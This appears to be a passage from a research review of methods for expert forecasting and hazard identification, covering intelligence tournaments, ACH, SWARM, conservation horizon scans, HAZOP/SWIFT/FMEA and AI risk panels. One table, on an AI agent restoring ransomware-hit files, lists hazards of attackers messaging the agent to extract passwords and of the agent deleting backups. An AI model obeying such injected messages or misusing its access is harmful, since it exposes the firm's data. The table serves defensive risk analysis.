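A randomised trial of the kind O'Hagan suggests could assign reef specialists to use IDEA, to hold an ordinary meeting that ends with an agreed estimate, or to answer twice alone. The group working alone would show how much reconsidering an answer contributes. Researchers would need to average that group's answers too, so that they didn't attribute the benefit of averaging to IDEA. The trial would still only test estimates, so participants would get no credit for noticing a threat to the reef that the questions had missed.

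## What has been tested in intelligence analysis?

Intelligence analysts judge what foreign governments and armed groups are doing and might do next, usually from incomplete evidence. American agencies faced heavy criticism for failing to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001 and for misjudging Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002. They and their funders then tried two different ways of structuring analysts' work. The first prescribes the steps of an analyst's reasoning, while the second asks for probabilities on precise questions and scores the answers, without prescribing how analysts reach them.

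Scored forecasting has much better evidence. Unlike the conservation studies, this evidence includes an experiment that randomly assigned people to work alone or to talk freely in teams.

### A forecasting tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a tournament in which five university groups competed to forecast world events. The group that won the first two years ran experiments on its own forecasters, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

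These forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012, and could update their probabilities until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and 199 closed over the two years. Accuracy didn't affect pay, but leader boards showed the best scores.

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each kind of training lasted about 45 minutes. Probability training taught people to look up how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and to avoid giving rival outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone,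 to work alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25.

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training helped more. People who saw others' forecasts did better than those who worked entirely alone, and teams did better still.

In the second year, the researchers kept probability training and teams, and put the 60 best performers from the first year, whom they called superforecasters, into five elite teams. The Brier scores in the table count the errors for both "yes" and "no", so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50 instead of 0.25.

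| Forecasters in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* illustrates these scores with someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time, which gives a score of 0.32. By the same arithmetic, untrained people working alone scored roughly the same in the middle two weeks as someone who is always 73% confident and right 73% of the time. The equivalent figures are 83% for trained teams and 89% for superforecasters.

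The superforecasters' lead has several possible causes, because the researchers chose them for their accuracy instead of assigning them at random. They were skilled, they worked with other skilled people, and they tried much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Luck wasn't the main cause, since their accuracy as a group didn't fall back towards the average in the second year. Some individuals did slip, however, and AI Impacts estimates that about 70% kept their superforecaster status from one year to the next.

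Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) report in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that more accurate forecasters tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. These are more useful signs than job titles and years of experience, which did not predict accuracy on questions about the Great Barrier Reef. But good forecasters aren't necessarily more accurate than specialists. In a later tournament on long-term risks to humanity, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

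The winning group also gained accuracy from how it combined forecasts. Its best formula gave some forecasters more weight, discounted old forecasts and "extremized" the result, which means pushing it away from 50%. Extremizing helps because people who each hold a different piece of evidence are individually too cautious. If several of them say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn 70% into about 84%. But if they all say 70% because they read the same article, extremizing makes the combined forecast overconfident. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* notes that the best predictions were extremized forecasts from small teams of superforecasters, and that the best of these teams beat the combined forecast of everyone in the project.

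### Free talk, recorded forecasts

Team members used a website to share news articles, explain their reasoning and criticise each other's, in whatever order they liked. Nobody ran the discussions as a SHELF or IDEA facilitator would, and members didn't have to answer privately first or agree on a final answer. The organisers fixed only the questions, the form of the answers and the scoring.

Mellers and colleagues knew that teams might do badly because of groupthink, or because members might fail to share what only they knew, as Stasser and Titus's students had. The teams may have avoided the worst of these problems because each member kept a separate forecast and had a personal score at stake. Members also wrote on a website, so nobody had to wait for a turn to speak. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

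It also didn't test conversation on its own, because team members received extra training in how to give constructive criticism and hold each other to high standards of evidence, and they could see their team's score. People who posted more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but this may be because keen forecasters comment more.

Teams could still be badly wrong. In September 2011 the organisers asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, based on how often such events had happened before, and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the organisers counted this as a "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, roughly what a constant forecast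 of 15% would have earned, which was worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. The result shows that a team can score worse than a less careful forecaster when something unlikely occurs, but one surprise doesn't show that the method was wrong, since events with a 15% chance do happen.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A structured analytic technique is a prescribed reasoning procedure for intelligence analysts. Such techniques began as optional tricks of the trade. They became a standard part of training after 2004, when Congress reformed the intelligence agencies. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed, is one of the best known. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, list its eight steps:

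1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the important evidence.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Rate how well they fit, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), finishing one row before starting the next.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the negative ratings only. The hypothesis with the least against it is the most likely.
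6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical pieces of evidence meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. List future observations to watch for.

Working along the rows is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It keeps analysts focused on the evidence rather than on their favourite hypothesis.

Suppose a firm's files have become unreadable. An analyst suspects a ransomware gang, a foreign state pretending to be one, or a faulty software update.

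| Evidence | Gang | Foreign state | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ransom note appeared | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| The code matches the gang's earlier malware | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| The gang attacked two similar firms this month | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody answers at the payment address | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| The firm has little that a foreign state would want | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** | **−4** |

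ACH ranks the foreign state first, although most people would suspect the gang. The method ignores positive ratings, so the three strong pieces of evidence for the gang don't count. It also has no step for considering how often gangs and states attack firms like this one.

Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule about negative ratings comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but an unanswered payment address doesn't disprove that a gang attacked this particular firm. A small change in one rating can also change the ranking. If the analyst had rated the payment address −1 instead of −2, the gang and the state would have tied. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, three analysts broadly agree about the evidence but rank two hypotheses in three different ways, only because they differ on when an inconsistency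 deserves a −2.

### Fifty British analysts

Mandel and colleagues then tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH and use it on a problem. The other half used whatever approach they liked and learned ACH afterwards.

The analysts had to work out which of four invented tribes a detainee belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and had 12 clues. One clue was that the detainee was under 40, as were 90% of people in the two largest tribes and 10% in the others. The correct probabilities are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. They come from multiplying each tribe's population share by the probability of each clue in that tribe, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent within each tribe.

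| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between ratings of clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. ACH made analysts much better at recognising which clues were useful, but they didn't turn this into better probabilities. Among analysts with no set method, those who judged the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, but there was almost no such link among those using ACH. Mandel and colleagues suggest that rating the evidence row by row helps people compare clues, but that the crude adding-up rule stops them from combining the clues properly.

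They also conclude that ACH can make assessments worse, but the main result doesn't establish this. The confidence interval for the difference in error runs from 0.02 in favour of ACH to 0.11 against it. This is decent evidence that ACH didn't help much on this problem, but it doesn't show whether ACH did harm.

Both groups did poorly. Random answers had an average error of 0.33, but giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.13, lower than the typical analyst's in either group. The main problem was that the analysts' probabilities added up to far more than 100%. When Mandel and colleagues asked the same analysts whether the detainee came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 100%. People often give a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts. An AI risk panel that estimates many separate scenarios could inflate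 the total in the same way.

The researchers afterwards adjusted each analyst's four probabilities just enough to make them add up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% became 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This cut the average error by 35%, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount, so the gain from averaging was mostly noise cancelling out. But averaging also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which it didn't do for random answers. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the benefit.

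Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real analysts rarely get complete lists of hypotheses and exact percentages. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason for ACH to work better on harder problems. This is a reasonable challenge to its supporters, but the experiment used only one problem, so it didn't test whether ACH works better on harder ones. ACH might help more when analysts have to come up with the hypotheses themselves.

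Earlier experiments, reviewed by RAND researchers Artner, Girven and Bruce in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, are inconclusive. In a study from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004, Mitre Corporation researchers found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only in people who weren't professional analysts. Other techniques have also had mixed results. For example, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

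### The case for rigour and transparency

Supporters of structured techniques argue that accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. An official who reads a list of assumptions can reject one and see how that affects the conclusion, instead of having to take a statement like "we judge that an attack is unlikely" on trust. Colleagues can also use a shared table to find exactly where they disagree. Artner and colleagues compare this view of intelligence to football scouting, which helps a coach prepare for an opponent rather than predict the score.

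To see what the techniques contribute, Artner and colleagues read 63 reports from American agencies, mostly from 2013 and 2014. Only 18 showed signs of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Those 18 generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed current trends would continue. But the reviewers could usually see which reports used a technique, and analysts may have chosen the techniques for subjects that already had many possible outcomes. Artner and colleagues describe the review as a pilot and don't generalise from it. They also didn't check whether any of the forecasts came true.

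Transparency has value apart from accuracy, as long as the table shows how the analyst actually reached the conclusion. The British experiment casts some doubt on this. If ratings of the evidence have almost no connection to the quality of the final probabilities, a reader who inspects the ratings learns little about whether to trust the conclusion.

Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long, especially for urgent reports. Supporters reply that using them early saves time in later editing.

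### Grading the reasoning

American intelligence agencies also have official standards for analysis, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its nine "tradecraft" standards include describing the quality of sources, explaining uncertainty, separating evidence from assumptions, considering alternatives, arguing logically and making accurate judgments. However, Artner and colleagues found that the agencies' own quality reviews don't measure accuracy.

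*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman) identifies three assumptions behind these standards: that different reviewers can apply them consistently, that they capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning produces accurate judgments. The paper's experiments support the first two to some extent, especially after reviewers had basic training, but didn't test the third.

*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) recommends using at least three reviewers to grade a report. In the study, 15 people graded 64 reports. Individual grades were unreliable, but combined grades had good to excellent reliability.

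Reviewers can agree with each other and still grade the wrong thing, such as polished writing. Van Gelder (2019) points out in *The ODNI rating scale issues abound* that there is no independent measure of a report's quality, which would be the usual check on reviewers' grades.

### SWARM and Contending Analyses

IARPA's next attempt, the CREATE programme, combined structured techniques with crowdsourcing. It funded four teams to build software that would help analysts reason together. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who led one of the teams, told the government technology magazine GCN that existing techniques could be "kludgy and clunky".

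The University of Melbourne's platform, SWARM, was much less prescriptive than ACH. Analysts debated and drafted reports together online, somewhat like Wikipedia editors, and didn't have to structure their arguments formally. Van Gelder, who co-led the project, told GCN that it required "ongoing disagreement" and didn't aim for consensus.

The light procedure around this debate is called Contending Analyses. Members first consider different analyses independently, to avoid agreeing too early. They then weigh these against each other and choose the most promising one for the team's report, according to the *SWARM Platform Team Analysis Guide*. Like IDEA and the nominal group technique, the procedure starts with independent work, but members contribute whole arguments, which cannot be averaged.

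*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), written by the platform's developers, compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on SWARM with reports those analysts produced using their organisations' usual methods and tools. The SWARM reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of similar width, a randomly chosen SWARM report would be better reasoned than a randomly chosen ordinary one about 83% of the time. For comparison, the non-significant difference in accuracy between the two groups of British analysts was 0.45 standard deviations, which on the same assumption means that an analyst using ACH would do worse than one not using it about 62% of the time.

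This is a very large effect, and it is more relevant because the comparison was with professionals' normal work rather than with students. But SWARM differed from normal work in several ways at once, including the software, the collaboration and Contending Analyses, so the result doesn't show how much the procedure contributed. The developers were also testing their own product. Above all, they measured the quality of reasoning in the reports, not the accuracy of forecasts, and a report with well-explained sources and assumptions can still be wrong.

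CREATE ended in February 2020. That spring, about 100 Australian researchers used SWARM to analyse ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, and delivered a report to the health minister after three weeks, according to IARPA. Wright (2020), in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, found technical and cultural obstacles to using SWARM for everyday work in Australian intelligence agencies, but thought it would be useful sooner for training.

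### Fixing the answers or fixing the reasoning

The tournament and SWARM both left the discussion largely free, and both had better results than ACH, which prescribes each step of the reasoning. This suggests that organisers gain more from specifying what people must produce than how they must think. The evidence is indirect, because no experiment has compared scored forecasting, ACH and SWARM on the same questions. A classified prediction market provides a fairly close comparison. American analysts traded on the outcomes of questions like those in their regular work, and Mandel and colleagues report that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than the agencies' conventional analysis.

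An AI risk panel could easily copy some parts of the tournament. Its members could write down probabilities on precise questions, argue freely, update their answers and let someone else combine them. It would be harder to give them feedback as quickly as the tournament did, since its forecasters learned the outcomes after about three months on average.

Structured techniques may still be useful before anyone estimates a probability. One document that Artner and colleagues read came from a "what if" exercise, in which analysts from several agencies assumed that a particular disaster had happened and worked out what could have caused it, who might have been responsible and how they might have done it. The analysts deliberately didn't estimate its likelihood. Artner and colleagues thought the document gave a strong warning, but they couldn't tell whether the same analysts would have thought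 of fewer dangers without the exercise.

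## Which methods find hazards that nobody has listed?

Nobody has a full list of hazards to check a panel's list against, whereas researchers can eventually check a forecast against what happened. If a panel names 30 ways a new AI model could cause harm, it may have found nearly all of them or hardly any.

Researchers can check a search for hazards indirectly, either by running a second search to see how much the first one missed or by waiting some years to see which warnings came true. Hospital researchers have tried the first check and conservationists the second.

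### How much did both panels miss?

Suppose two panels study the same AI model. One finds 20 hazards and the other finds 25, with 10 in common. The second panel therefore found half of the first panel's hazards. If it also found half of all the others, its 25 hazards are half of the total:

total ≈ (20 × 25) ÷ 10 = 50

Together, the panels found 35 different hazards (20 + 25 − 10), so about 15 remain unfound. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

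The estimate works only if the searches are independent, so that a hazard on the first panel's list is no more likely than any other hazard to appear on the second's. Usually it is more likely, because some hazards are obvious and experts tend to read the same reports. The extra overlap lowers the estimate and makes the lists seem more complete than they are. Suppose there are really 100 hazards, and each panel has a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 well-known ones but only a 5% chance of finding each of the 80 obscure ones. Each panel will find about 22 hazards, and about 16 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 30.

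Panels can also be too different. If a panel of virologists finds 20 hazards, a panel of bankers finds 25, and they have one in common, the formula gives an estimate of 500 hazards. Neither number is safe to plan around, but the overlap is still informative. If two panels answer the same question and list mostly different hazards, at least one list is incomplete. If their lists mostly match, both panels may still have missed the same hazards.

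### An annual search for surprises

Conservationists run an annual horizon scan, an organised search for emerging issues that are not yet widely recognised. Sutherland and Ockendon's *Conservation issues on the horizon* traces the scan to a failure to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later, but they might have foreseen them if they had been looking.

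Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe the steps of the 17th scan:

1. Twenty-six scientists, practitioners and policymakers each submitted two to five issues, after consulting an estimated 700 people between them. This produced 96 issues.
2. The organisers removed six issues that were outside the scan's scope and merged duplicates, which left 88. Each participant privately scored all of them from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact over the next five to ten years. Participants received the issues in one of three orders, so that the same issues didn't always come last, when people were tired.
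3. The organisers turned the scores into ranks and took the top issues forward, leaving out most of those that more than 55% of participants had already heard of. Participants could ask to keep an issue that would otherwise drop out, and they saved one. This left 35.
4. Each participant looked into four or five issues that somebody else had submitted. The group then discussed all 35 at a workshop and privately scored each one again. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the final list.

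In the scan, as in Delphi and IDEA, participants score privately before and after a discussion, but they also supply the issues they score. People outside the panel suggested five of the final 15 issues, which is a good argument for asking widely. One was the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind in Ukraine, where there may be 2,900 km of it for every kilometre of the front line. Another was that weight-loss drugs might reduce demand for beef, and so for farmland.

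Using the median score stops one enthusiast from pushing an issue onto the list, but it may also exclude a good idea that only two or three participants understand. Sutherland and Ockendon wrote that they had particularly struggled to find people with a good grasp of new technologies, so this could be a real problem for unfamiliar technical hazards.

### Ten years after the first scan

In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) used scientific papers and news coverage to assess what had become of the 15 topics from the first scan in 2009. They judged that five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had had widespread effects, six had had moderate effects, one had had low effects, and three had not emerged. So 11 of the 15, or 73%, had at least moderate effects, which sounds impressive for topics that were supposed to be obscure.

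Some of the scan's topics weren't very obscure. Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, asked representatives of 12 conservation organisations about the same 15 topics. Only 23% had heard of microplastic pollution, but 92% had heard of assisted colonisation, which means moving species to new areas as the climate changes. Six topics would have failed the 2026 scan's 55% rule on these figures, although some representatives may have heard of them through the scan itself. For 12 of the 15 topics, at least one organisation was working on the issue before the scan. Much of the scan's success therefore came from picking little-discussed issues that would grow, rather than from finding issues that nobody had noticed. Synthetic meat is a better example of foresight, since none of the organisations was working on it.

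It is also hard to say whether 73% is a good result without a comparison group, because many environmental problems and new technologies get more attention over a decade whether or not a panel picks them. The issues the panel considered and rejected in 2009 would make a natural comparison. If those grew just as often, the scoring and discussion added little.

The review also didn't count the issues that the scan missed. A scan that found 11 important issues and missed 50 would have the same record as one that found the same 11 and missed none. Somebody who had never seen the 2009 list could write down the issues that mattered most to conservation by 2019, then check how many of them the panel had chosen or at least received. Ideally, this person would not be an organiser, because the same lead author ran the scan and reviewed it.

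It can be hard to tell even whether a scan correctly anticipated an issue. The 2016 scan listed artificial superintelligence, and its organisers now say the issue has developed rapidly, but the developments they describe are mostly uses of AI in conservation, such as identifying species and making maps. Although AI has advanced very quickly since 2016, such a broad topic would have counted as a success under many different outcomes.

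A warning that helps to prevent harm can look like a false alarm. The 2016 scan also warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, and an international agreement has prevented it since 2021. The organisers accept that they can't tell whether listing an issue affects what happens to it. The environmental news site Mongabay describes the scans' purpose as preparedness rather than accuracy. Preparedness is a reasonable aim, but it is even harder to measure than accuracy.

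Scans for invasive species are easier to check because they name species. In *Horizon scanning for invasive alien species with the potential to threaten biodiversity*, experts considered 591 species not native to Great Britain and agreed that 93 posed at least a medium risk. They ranked the quagga mussel as the top concern, and it turned up in Britain five months later, according to *Trouble on the horizon*. The experts were right, but five months left little time to prepare. *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* objects that finding a listed species doesn't show that the list prevented any damage. It and *Trouble on the horizon* also question whether ranking species should count as horizon scanning, since true scanning looks for new issues and trends. The same objection applies to a panel that ranks familiar AI risks.

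### Prompts from safety engineering

A horizon scan finds an issue only if somebody happens to think of it. Safety engineers instead go through a system piece by piece, using prompts to consider failures they might not otherwise have thought of.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which dates from the 1970s, a team combines guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with each important property of a system. For a pipe that carries coolant to a chemical reactor, the team would consider no flow, more flow, less flow and reverse flow. For each one, it would ask what could cause it and what would happen next. The team has to think about coolant flowing backwards even if none of its members has ever seen that happen.

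The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) uses broader prompts and is usually quicker. A facilitator takes a group through the system and asks questions beginning "What if ...?" In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the team takes each part of a system or step of a process and asks how it could fail, why, and with what effect.

Suppose a firm plans to let an AI agent restore its files after a ransomware attack. The methods might lead to different hazards:

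| Method | Prompt | Possible hazard |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | "More" access than intended | The agent can delete backups as well as restore them |
| HAZOP | Restoring files "early" | The agent restores files before anyone has removed the malware |
| SWIFT | "What if the attackers can send messages to the agent?" | The attackers trick it into revealing passwords |
| FMEA | How could the step "check the backup" fail? | The agent approves a backup that contains the malware |

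FMEA teams usually then rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, and multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British lung radiotherapy centre gave unnecessary breathing coaching a score of 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Overriding a failed dose check scored 9 × 4 × 10 = 360, so it ranked lower despite being much more severe. This scoring is a crude form of risk estimation, and a team can use FMEA to find failures without trusting the scores.

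Analysts still need judgment to use the prompts. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP can give questionable results when the boundaries of the study are vague or when there are too many or too few guidewords. HAZOP also depends greatly on the analysts and how well they work together. Applying eight guidewords to 50 properties gives 400 deviations to discuss and 79,800 possible pairs of deviations, so a team could easily miss a disaster that needs two things to go wrong at once.

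These methods also take a lot of time. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in a children's hospital proposed 19 subjects for FMEA over six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven of the other subjects because the participants didn't have time.

### Two workshops on one clinic

If prompts make a search thorough, two careful teams studying the same system should produce similar lists of hazards. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested this at a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One group used SWIFT for two hours, and the other used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours, including lunch. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both had the same facilitators and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's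 tasks.

| | SWIFT | FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Missed by the other group | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches differ because one group sometimes split a risk that the other treated as a single item.)

Each group missed more than half of the other's risks, including serious ones. The SWIFT group partly identified five of the 12 risks that the FMEA group put in the most serious category for further action, and missed the other seven, including staff recording the wrong dose.

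Potts and colleagues used a small-sample version of the overlap formula, counted each partial match as half, and estimated a total of 190 risks. The same formula gives about 150 if partial matches count as full ones and about 260 if they don't count. Deciding what counts as a match is also a matter of opinion, and two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they first compared the lists independently.

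Even 260 would leave out some important risks. The shared diagram covered only the work that the clinic controlled. Earlier investigations had found that communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, was a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples. The overlap formula can't account for hazards that both groups missed because they worked from the same diagram.

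In less structured discussions, the clinic's governance board had raised some of the missing problems, including the reliability of its blood-testing machines and the suitability of its rooms. Neither workshop covered these properly. The comparison isn't fair, because the board met regularly and had different members. But it shows that ordinary discussion can find hazards that a structured method misses, especially hazards that don't belong to any one step of a process.

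The study can't show which workshop method is better, because only one group used each method. Potts and colleagues thought SWIFT was less effective, partly on the grounds that only the FMEA participants said they had learned of new hazards. But their table of answers shows that all five SWIFT participants said the same. SWIFT also produced about 30 risks an hour, compared with about 13 for FMEA, though the FMEA group spent some of its time rating the risks.

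The choice of participants may affect which hazards are found as much as the choice of method. Potts and colleagues describe an earlier test by Shebl and colleagues, in which two groups used FMEA on the same process. The groups described the process similarly, but only a few risks appeared on both lists. An organisation that can run two workshops would probably find more hazards by using a separate group for each, even if both use the same method. It should find still more if the groups don't start from the same diagram.

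### Guidewords for AI

HAZOP is easiest to use when engineers know what each part of a system is supposed to do. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, and it can't be divided into parts as neatly as a chemical plant can. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) calls it infeasible to apply HAZOP directly to such complex systems, and proposes dividing them into levels and studying each separately. This makes the task manageable, but hazards from interactions between levels could still be hard to see.

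*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes another approach, by Wisakanto and colleagues. Analysts start from aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects and what its tools allow it to do. They trace how each could lead to harm. This seems better suited to a model that thousands of firms will use in different ways, though analysts still have to think of those uses.

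Koessler and Schuett also recommend working backwards from a harm with a fishbone diagram. The harm is the head of the fish, and a group adds possible causes as bones by repeatedly asking "how might that occur?" For example, it could start with "hospitals across the country lose their records" and work back to an AI model that helped the attackers. The method is less suitable when causes reinforce each other, as they might if competing developers each cut back on safety because the others had.

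Few studies have tested these adaptations. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, tried a version of HAZOP that compares what a system does with what its users expect. For example, participants consider what would happen if a robot had less autonomy than its user expects. Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis used it to study Ari, an assistive robot.

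The guideword "more" led the group to hazards such as addiction to the robot and loss of the user's confidence, while "opposite" led to deception. The group also identified a hazard that Menon and Rainer call "lack of associative control", in which the robot's reaction to an activity changes what that activity means to the user. This hazard and the loss of confidence were missing from typical lists, including a British standard on robot ethics. The group found both even though it ran out of time before using every guideword.

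This result is promising because Menon and Rainer checked for hazards that weren't already listed. But they had no comparison group. Although participants believed they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, five people given an afternoon to examine the robot freely might have found just as many. All the participants thought the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part. Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator should mostly take notes during this discussion, so their method becomes more like an open-ended workshop as it goes on.

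Developers may not use a good method if it takes too much work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) say that firms rarely use FMEA or STPA, which looks for ways a system's controls could fail, on products that contain machine learning. They propose having language models do some of the work, with people checking the important steps. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, an early trial, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT about possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system and thought its answers could help human analysts. Neither paper compares the hazards that different methods find in a frontier AI model.

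### Starting from a list, or ending with one

A quicker option is to give experts a list of known AI risks. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend such lists because they can reveal blind spots and provide material for other techniques. For instance, a cybersecurity specialist who would never have thought of bioweapons will see them on the list. Lists also help experts use the same names for the same hazards, which makes different panels' findings easier to compare.

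But Koessler and Schuett also warn that a list can give a misleading sense of completeness. A long, neatly organised list looks thorough even when it isn't, and people may spend their time sorting its entries instead of looking for new ones. At the British radiotherapy centre, a facilitator listed 34 possible failures and sent them to the staff to score. After a meeting, the group removed two and added four. We can't tell from the study whether the facilitator had found nearly everything or whether the staff would have thought of many more if they had started with a blank page.

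Experts can get some of the benefits of both open-ended methods and lists by using the list last. They could first write down hazards privately, which also avoids losing ideas while people wait to speak, as happens in brainstorming groups. They could then work through guidewords or what-if questions before comparing their results with existing lists. They would add any hazards they had missed and look more closely at any that the lists didn't include. Nobody seems to have tested this order directly, but it takes little extra effort and keeps the list from shaping the experts' first ideas. A fixed list, like the 24 risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes more sense for estimation, where experts' answers need to be comparable.

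Open searches tend to produce more hazards than anyone can study in detail. The 12 conservation organisations dealt with this by naming events that would make them take an issue more seriously. For example, the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds would reconsider the risks of spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet if a government or company started doing it. An AI developer could set aside a speculative hazard until, say, a model passed a particular test or criminals started selling a particular tool.

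*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also recommends that organisations record the scope, assumptions and methods of each search, and any later changes to the list. If the warfarin clinic had written "excludes communication with other services" at the top of its list, readers would have known to check that communication for hazards next.

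## What have panels and workshops on frontier AI produced?

Several structured panels on frontier AI have published enough detail to show where their numbers came from. The smallest was a two-hour video call with fewer than ten people. For the largest, the organisers sent three rounds of questionnaires to 272 people. In each case the organisers chose the hazards and the experts estimated them. Open-ended workshops on AI have produced scenarios and arguments, but much less detailed records of what each participant thought.

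### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland and published in June 2026, had the largest panel, with 272 experts. The study took its 24 risks from a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The experts answered in three rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three.

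Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, just over eight on average. As a result, 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings, AI-written summaries of the comments, and the comments themselves.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points between five levels of harm over the next five years. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Two of them are enough to show how it works:

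| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Suppose an expert gives the five levels 10, 20, 30, 25 and 15 points. That expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, and the average severity is 0.10 × 1 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.15 × 5, or 3.15. The researchers then averaged these figures across experts.

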